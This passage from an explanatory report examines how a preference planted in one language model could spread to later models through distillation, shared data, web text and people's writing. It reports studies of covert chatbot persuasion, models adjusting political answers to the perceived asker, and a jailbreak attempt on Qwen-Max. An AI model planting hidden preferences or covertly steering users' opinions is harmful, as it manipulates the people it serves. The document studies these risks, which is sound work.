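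- A company may have built its model on another company's open weights, in which case the name could have come with the weights.
- The answer may really come from the other model, as it did when Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude.

A model that names itself correctly may still have been distilled from another model. Microsoft deliberately trained Phi-4 on output from GPT models, but Phi-4 did not have the highest score on a test of identity confusion in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). The paper suggests that Microsoft had carefully selected the data about Phi-4's identity. A developer can easily search its training data for the word "ChatGPT" but is much less likely to search for an unexplained fondness for Orlick.

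In the same study, researchers tried to get around the safety training of Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and the model repeatedly declined to play a role and then called itself Claude. The researchers concluded that Qwen-Max had absorbed much of Claude's safety training. But Qwen-Max could have learned this response from conversations posted online, and developers who write similar safety rules will get similar refusals from their models. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to distilled models. Both claims could be partly right, because a model can learn how Claude words a refusal without learning to refuse the same dangerous requests.

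### Tests of a model's ancestry

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that overlapping word sequences alone could not reliably identify which "teacher" model's outputs a "student" model had been trained on. Grammatical patterns worked better. Students tended to favour the same sequences of adjectives, nouns and verbs as their teacher, even when the words differed.

Rawat and colleagues instead compared each student with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they measured how predictable its answers were to the student and to the earlier version, which they called the reference. The score is

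f = ℓ_R − ℓ_S,

where ℓ_R and ℓ_S are the average surprise per token (the negative logarithm of its probability) for the reference and the student. The teacher with the highest average score is the most likely source.

In an invented example, a student model has an average surprise of 0.9 on teacher A's answers and 0.7 on teacher B's, while the reference model has 1.3 and 0.8. A is the more likely teacher because the student's surprise is 0.4 below the reference model's on A's answers and only 0.1 below on B's. The student's surprise may be lower on B's answers simply because they are easier to predict.

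The method picked the right teacher for all 19 small models that the researchers had distilled themselves. It also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly distilled models. In a separate test, it needed only 32 training examples to identify the teacher. But when the researchers hid R1's written reasoning and used only its final answers, the method failed for all seven. This is a serious limitation, because many commercial models hide or summarise their reasoning.

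It is much harder to tell whether a model has been distilled at all. When the researchers set the detection threshold without examples from the teacher in question, they got only 46 of 76 decisions right, compared with about 38 expected from guessing.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models of uncertain origin. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, most resembled o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba had released the previous November. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released that March, most resembled R1. If both results reflect distillation, text from QwQ-32B-Preview helped to train R1, and text from R1 helped to train QwQ-32B. A planted preference could have spread through two model generations in about four months, far faster than through web crawls.

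The researchers call these results preliminary. Both companies' models could have learned from o1 instead of from each other. The method also ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as the most likely teachers of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, but the only reference model available from OpenAI was the very old GPT-2 XL.

Another test relied on o1's unusually frequent use of rare characters. The researchers replaced these characters with plain codes and measured how much more surprising the text became to a model, relative to its reference model. The increase was 0.06 to 0.07 for students they had trained on o1's answers, and 0.94 for R1. R1's much higher value suggests that something else contributed, perhaps its much older reference model. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study.

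These tests used mathematics problems and measured style and wording. A model trained on 32 mathematics answers could show clear signs of its teacher without having picked up any of the teacher's opinions.

### Whether political restrictions pass on

DeepSeek's R1 refuses many questions about subjects that are sensitive in China or answers them with the official position. *R1dacted* (2025) reports a test of the six models distilled from R1, which censored only a very small proportion of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. In one refusal, a distilled model ignored the question and introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, so it had picked up at least some of R1's habits.

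The result is good evidence that a strong political restriction can mostly disappear in distillation, but it doesn't show why. The distillation data may have contained few political questions, or the restrictions may have been too weak to replace what the Qwen and Llama models had already learned. The test measured censorship, so it could have missed a student model that answered every question with a slight bias towards China's government.

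Even the few remaining refusals may not have come from R1. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 also refuses some harmless political prompts, and left the effect of distillation on refusals to future research.

A student model can also acquire a political restriction that its teacher doesn't have, because the student's developer chooses what to ask the teacher to write. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to avoid these subjects.

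Later training can remove such restrictions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of R1 that developers fine-tuned on factual answers to questions it had refused. These versions refused fewer political questions and kept their reasoning ability. The developers knew which subjects to cover because R1's refusals were easy to see. A preference for Orlick would be harder to remove this way, since a developer has little reason to suspect a problem when a model recommends a good camera.

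## Shared preferences among models from different developers

Language models from competing companies often give the same answers, make the same mistakes and recommend the same brands. If they already share a preference, most machine-written text on the subject will reflect it. If they differ, text from the other models will dilute a preference planted in one of them. Researchers have measured this similarity in many ways but know much less about its causes, of which distillation is only one.

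### Why a better shared predictor can leave everyone worse off

In a monoculture, many people or firms rely on systems that make the same choices and errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared system is more accurate than the alternatives. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm uses either its own ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

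In an invented example, only one of three candidates is good. A firm's own ranking puts her first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm puts her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Neither method distinguishes between the two weak candidates.

| Rankings used | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 41.25% | 41.25% | 82.5% |
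| A uses the algorithm, B its own | 47.5% | 38% | 85.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Firms A and B each do better using the hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Both then end up worse off than if they had kept their own rankings. When the algorithm ranks a good candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas a firm with its own ranking might have corrected the other's mistake.

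Later work gives less cause for concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) rejects several common objections to monoculture, but accepts that several different algorithms provide more information than one, if that one is no better than the others.

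The hiring result doesn't apply directly to cameras, because two customers can buy the same model. What carries over is the loss of a second opinion. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A shopper who consults several assistants may likewise get fewer separate opinions than it seems.

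### Shared mistakes

Two models can both give a correct answer without being much alike, so their mistakes are better evidence of similarity. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the two picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

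Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, though the two models have no publicly stated connection.

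Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who got a question wrong would also tend to choose the same ones.

More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The vote may have done worse than the best model both because the models shared errors and because it gave weak and strong models equal weight.

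*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a smaller group of 15 leading models, all 15 failed the same 16 of 480 questions. That is far more shared failures than the correlations between pairs of models predicted, and the excess remained when the group contained only one model per developer.

Shared errors in forecasting are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes all the errors in the same direction, even if the forecasters worked independently.

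### Similar answers to open questions

A recommendation between two good cameras has no correct answer, so tests with open questions are more relevant to this kind of advice. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open questions 50 times each. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

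These scores exaggerate the likeness. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20–32% of pairs of answers with different ideas also scored above 0.8, only because they answered the same request. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the likeness is real. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so these results don't show how much more alike models' answers are than people's.

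Parikh's census used one-word answers, which can be compared without a similarity score. In each of 14 categories, Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer, so each model had one vote. On average, the leading answer won 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's. Models that avoided the favourite often shared a second choice. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, for instance, 91% of the answers were mustard.

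A study of citations comes closer to testing how models choose between similar products. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned invented authors and random dates to 120 real research papers on one topic. They showed eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 of the papers at a time and let them cite at most ten. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23–30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Models from different companies favoured the same papers almost as consistently as models from the same company did.

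Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, although one of them completed 41 of the 53 expert tasks. The best mixture of models still had 55% of the excess concentration. Mixing models would dilute a preference planted in one model much more easily than one that all eleven share.

### Brand recommendations

In Parikh's study of taste, the most common brand in a product category made up 76% of answers on average when models were asked to name one, and between 60% and 69% when they were asked to choose or recommend one. Where the wording of the question changed the favourite, it did so in similar ways across developers. For example, models named Nike as a running shoe and Chrome as a browser, but recommended Brooks and Firefox.

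The clearest difference between companies was in how often their models recommended their own assistants. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models did so in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) used longer questions, written for customers with different priorities, such as low prices or environmental standards. They asked three models 2,070 of these questions in March 2025. The table shows the brand that each model most often included in its first five suggestions, and how often it did so.

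| Product | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla, 92% | Tesla, 91% | Tesla, 89% |
| Smartphones | Samsung, 97% | Samsung, 91% | Samsung, 100% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 77% | Marriott, 64% | Marriott, 43% |
| Running shoes | Nike, 86% | Brooks, 70% | Nike, 73% |
| Laptops | Dell, 85% | Lenovo, 70% | Dell, 82% |

Being one of five suggestions is a weak sign of preference, because a model could include both Dell and Lenovo every time. The models also differed in which countries they favoured. GPT-4o and Gemini strongly favoured American companies and places, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did so less. For weekend trips, Gemini's ten most frequent suggestions were all American cities, but DeepSeek suggested European cities about 2.7 times as often as American ones. The models may have assumed an American customer because the questions were in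 English, but all three received the same questions, so this can't explain the difference between them.

Models from different companies also share a preference for well-known brands. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a test in which three models chose between one established skincare brand and nine invented ones. Only the names differed, and the models recommended the established brand in all 670 trials. If Orlick were completely new, a preference for it planted in one model would have to compete with text from many other models that favoured older brands.

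### Political leanings

Most audits find that models from different companies lean left politically. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, compared six models with American survey respondents on 1,540 questions. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of the questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that seven of eight models leaned left. The eighth, Grok, was slightly right of centre, but the difference could be due to chance. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) describes leading models as left-leaning or centrist and biased against right-conservative parties.

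The agreement is weaker on international disputes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 mostly international issues. When asked directly, all nine took the same side on 11 of them, including the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek supported China's position on all five questions about China, and was the only model to do so on minority rights, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. It was the only Chinese model tested, so the result can't show whether models from other Chinese developers would agree with it.

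Prompts can change these leanings a great deal. On 500 especially partisan questions, the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested gave answers closer to those of Democrats 70–77% of the time. This fell to 14–43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked which answer an unidentified person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how models adapt to the person who seems to be asking.

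Alali and colleagues found that models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. By contrast, several stages of roleplay in *PoliticsBench* moved no model by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale.

A leaning that models share in an audit may therefore not appear in published text. A conservative website that describes its readers in the prompt could get conservative articles from the same models that lean left in a survey. A camera site's prompt gives fewer clues about which brand to favor, so a model's default brand preference is more likely to appear in the site's articles.

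### Where the agreement comes from

At least five causes could produce this agreement, and several probably operate together. For each cause, the table lists a test that could help isolate it.

| Possible cause | Useful test |
|---|---|
| The same human writing | Train models only on text from before AI writing was common, and see whether they still agree |
| Similar post-training | Compare several companies' base models with their finished versions |
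| Data from the same vendors | Replace one shared dataset and retrain |
| Distillation | Put a harmless invented preference in one model's answers and look for it in other companies' models |
| AI-written text in web crawls | Train matching models on the same crawl with and without that text |

Some of the agreement already exists before post-training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that fine-tuning could reveal and strengthen similar answers but not introduce them. When Parikh gave open base models a short list of common answers in each category, the models ranked the overall favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. But recent base models were also trained on AI-written web pages, so this result can't show whether the agreement came from human sources or from other models' output.

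Similar output is also weak evidence of a direct link between two models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that tests based on such similarity are not always reliable. The similarity can mostly reflect a shared base model. In *TokenPrint* (2026), each of five models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 most closely matched another model from its base model's family, Qwen or Llama.

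Shared preferences with almost no source in human writing are more informative. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI write 20,000 stories. Just over half contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter contained the name Elias, which appeared about 900 times as often as in recent English novels.

The name was also rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model, so human writing is an unlikely explanation. AI-written text in the crawl is also unlikely to be the cause, at least for that model. Only 3.9% of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contained any of the 11 most typical words. The share was 3% in supervised fine-tuning, 8% in preference training and 11% in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that all four developers used similar preference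 data, but only the Allen Institute has published its data. If they are right, a small shared dataset can have a large effect on several companies' models. A planted preference might spread the same way.

Some invented names are specific enough to act as natural markers of the model that produced them. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models to make up experts. Claude models often invented Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova. Both pairs appear on hundreds of web pages. If a later GPT model began to invent Thorne and Petrova together, Gemini's output would be a likely source. A single name would be weaker evidence, because several models could have learned it from the same novels.

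So far, there is no sign that these names automatically become more common in later models. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%, although the name had spread online. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression at new releases. Their counts are consistent with that explanation, but the name could have become less common for other reasons.

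Training cutoffs could help narrow down how models came to share a preference. A model can't have learned Claude's invented names from pages that appeared after its training data ended. But researchers would need to check when each page really appeared. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 fake papers on Zenodo, a research archive, with claimed publication dates from 2020 to 2023. The archive registered 99% of them in March and April 2026. A developer who relied on the claimed dates could mistake fake papers for text written before ChatGPT's release.

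A model provider could test the remaining routes, distillation and web crawling, by inventing two lens brands. It would recommend one only in answers to paying customers and the other only on public web pages. If another company's model later recommended the first brand, the likely cause would be distillation, provided that no customer had posted those answers online. A recommendation of the second brand would suggest a web crawl.

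### What agreement does to the loop

Suppose five models each write a fifth of the synthetic text about cameras, and one has a planted preference of 20 points for Orlick. Assume also that half of all camera text is synthetic, human text is neutral and the gain is 1.4. The table shows how the other four models affect the next model.

| Preference of the other four models | Average lean of synthetic text | Next model's lean towards Orlick |
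|---|---|---|
| 5 points for Orlick | 8 points | 5.6 points |
| None | 4 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 points for Tavant | 0 points | 0 points |

A slight shared preference for Orlick doubles the effect, while an equally slight one for Tavant cancels it. A planted preference should therefore spread more easily if it favours a brand that other models already recommend.

These averages depend on how much published text each model writes. If most camera sites used the affected model, its preference would have more influence than those of the other four combined. So audits that give every model equal weight can't provide the affected fraction m.

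The cause of a shared preference affects how long it lasts. If the models learned it from human reviews, their successors will learn it from the same reviews, even if AI-written text is removed from the training data. Removing the models' pages should weaken the preference if they learned it from each other. A preference planted in a post-training dataset that all five companies buy could raise m to nearly 1 before any of their models had been trained on another's output.

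## Whether people carry AI opinions into their own writing

A model's opinion can also reach later models through people who adopt it and express it in their own writing, which AI detectors aren't meant to flag. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes this as a loop "one step upstream, in people". Developers can filter out synthetic text or pay people for new writing, but the human writing they collect can still reflect what models have told the people who wrote it.

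Researchers have tested parts of this route, usually over minutes rather than months.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. Those who saw suggestions were about twice as likely to argue for the model's side as those who wrote alone.

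The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The average shift was about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% unchanged from the assistant, so a detector of AI-written text might well miss the influence.

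Jakesch and colleagues had not measured opinions before the task. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, part of which did. In a first experiment with 1,485 people, an assistant that favoured standardised tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading a list of the same arguments did. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. A second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered four subjects, including the death penalty and fracking, on which the researchers had recorded opinions weeks earlier. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its view, while a control group did not. Warning people about the bias made no difference. The study measured only short-term effects.

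Suggestions can also influence the sentences people write themselves. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 writing sessions on the social media question. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as online bullying, was associated with 65% higher odds that the topic appeared in a person's own sentences. This figure may exaggerate the influence, because the assistant continued each person's text and so could suggest topics they had already raised. But writers with the critical assistant also wrote more about harms than writers with the favourable one, which is harder to explain that way.

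Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 writers, some of whom described arguing against suggestions they disagreed with. An assistant that praises Orlick could therefore provoke a loyal Tavant owner into writing a defence of Tavant.

### Publishing a model's text as one's own

People can spread a model's opinion without adopting it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had British adults write paragraphs on political questions, then edit a model's version until it reflected their opinion. In the main study, with 1,501 writers, people changed the model's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Readers judged the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. In a later test, AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human-written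 ones. A model could therefore influence people who have never used a chatbot.

The models in this study exaggerated a side that the writer had already chosen, but they may affect undecided writers differently. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports an experiment with 100 people in which heavy users of a model wrote nearly 70% more essays that took no side on whether money leads to happiness. However, fewer than 30 people were heavy users, and they chose how much to use the model, so they may have been less opinionated from the start.

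### How long a change of mind lasts

A photographer may write a review weeks after asking a chatbot for advice, when the chatbot's effect on their opinion has partly worn off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the conversation's effect on their political views remained.

In most such experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a particular subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for whatever they liked. For eight weeks, some of them had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive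 conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of the people with the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect among them was only about 0.06 standard deviations. Timing may explain a little more, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. If 40% of that effect had lasted a month, it would have been 0.14 standard deviations, still about four times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

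In a side experiment closer to the camera example, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks which camera to buy has also chosen the subject, and wants a recommendation. Few of a chatbot's users would encounter a planted preference for Orlick, but those who did might be unusually open to it.

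### Borrowed words

People pick up vocabulary from models. The spread across web pages of words that models favour is poor evidence of this, because a model may have written the pages. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and have since extended the work to 824,634 largely unscripted podcast episodes. They estimated how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, based on other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than estimated. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their estimates, but the increase was clear for only 13.

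The researchers also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, people described new pictures with the chatbot's word 58% of the time and with the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% of participants had noticed the pattern.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent anchor for future models. Their evidence is good for some words, but opinions are probably harder to pass on. A Tavant owner has more reason to defend a Tavant than most people have to defend "cup" against "mug". Even a word people have picked up from AI can lose popularity. In the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026, "delve" was 15% less common than the estimate in science and technology podcasts. By then many people knew it as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used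 it less. A preference for a camera isn't known as a sign of AI writing, so people would be less likely to avoid it deliberately.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which models learn what people believe and repeat it to them, people become more confident, and later models learn from the more confident people. According to their "lock-in hypothesis", a population can end up with a false belief that new evidence hardly affects. Their mathematical model gives the level of mutual trust between people and models at which this would happen, but it can't show how much real people trust models.

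Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, stood in for people. The copies began with different opinions on a question from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model combined all the opinions into one statement, and the 100 copies revised their opinions after reading it. On all four questions tested, the group ended up close to one extreme.

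The simulation is weak evidence about people. The copies received no new facts from outside, did not talk to each other, and may have shared leanings because they were all the same model. The simulation also involved no retraining, since every exchange took place in the prompt.

The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website. If updated models feed users' own ideas back to them, the range of ideas in users' messages should shrink faster after each update. On the main measure, which covered ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend turned downwards after all three updates the researchers could examine. Over the whole period, however, the range shrank among GPT-4 users and grew among GPT-3.5 users. In an analysis of the most active users, all six measures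 pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, because something else could have changed at about the same time as the models. A more basic weakness is that the measure captures what people write to a chatbot about, not what they believe. People might bring a narrower range of tasks to a new version without changing their minds. The data also don't show whether the updated models had learned anything from users' earlier beliefs.

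A loop of this kind could strengthen whichever view happened to get ahead, even if nobody had planted an opinion. Planting a preference for Orlick might give that side the early lead.

### Amplification against dilution

The earlier recurrence assumed that human writers stay neutral. To drop that assumption, let h be the number of points by which human text leans for each point of lean in the affected models. The shift after a one-off plant is then

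x(next) = k·[s·m + (1 − s)·h]·x

Nobody has measured h for cameras, but a rough guess is possible. Suppose that half the people who write about cameras have consulted an affected model, that they take on a third of its lean, and that 40% of this remains when they write. Then

h = 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.4 ≈ 0.067.

The 40% comes from the conversations with GPT-4o. The one-third figure is a guess, loosely based on an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. People judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and when a biased AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. Judging faces is very different from choosing a camera.

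If the synthetic share is 25%, all of it from affected models, and the gain is 1.4, the human route raises the multiplier from 0.35 to 0.42. A one-off preference would still fade, and a lasting plant of 5 points would settle near 8.6 points instead of 7.7. A one-off preference would grow only if h exceeded 0.62, meaning that human writers as a group took on more than three fifths of the models' lean. If enough writers argued against the models' opinions, h could be negative.

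The human route matters more if developers remove synthetic text. With a perfect filter, s is 0 and the multiplier is k·h, or about 0.09. A 5-point shift would then fall to about half a point in the next model, rather than zero.

A small change in opinion could matter more in an election than in a training corpus. Mor Naaman, who worked on the co-writing experiments, told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the result (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

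The calculation leaves out what people do with a recommendation. Someone who buys an Orlick on a chatbot's advice may forget the advice within a month but will probably keep the camera for years, and may review it. A planted preference could therefore lead to more reviews of Orlick even if every review is honest. But owners also learn about the camera by using it, and if the autofocus is poor, some will complain online. Friends, shop staff and magazine tests can also outweigh a chatbot's advice.

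No published study appears to follow an opinion from a model through people into a later model. In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno described the step from AI-influenced human writing back into training data as unstudied. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) concerns a related loop that runs through users' feedback rather than their published writing. To test the whole route, researchers could have one group of people shop for a camera with an affected model and another group with a neutral one. A month later, both groups would write about cameras without help, and the researchers would train a separate copy of the same model on each group's text. If the copy trained on the first group's text recommended Orlick more often, the preference would have passed through people.
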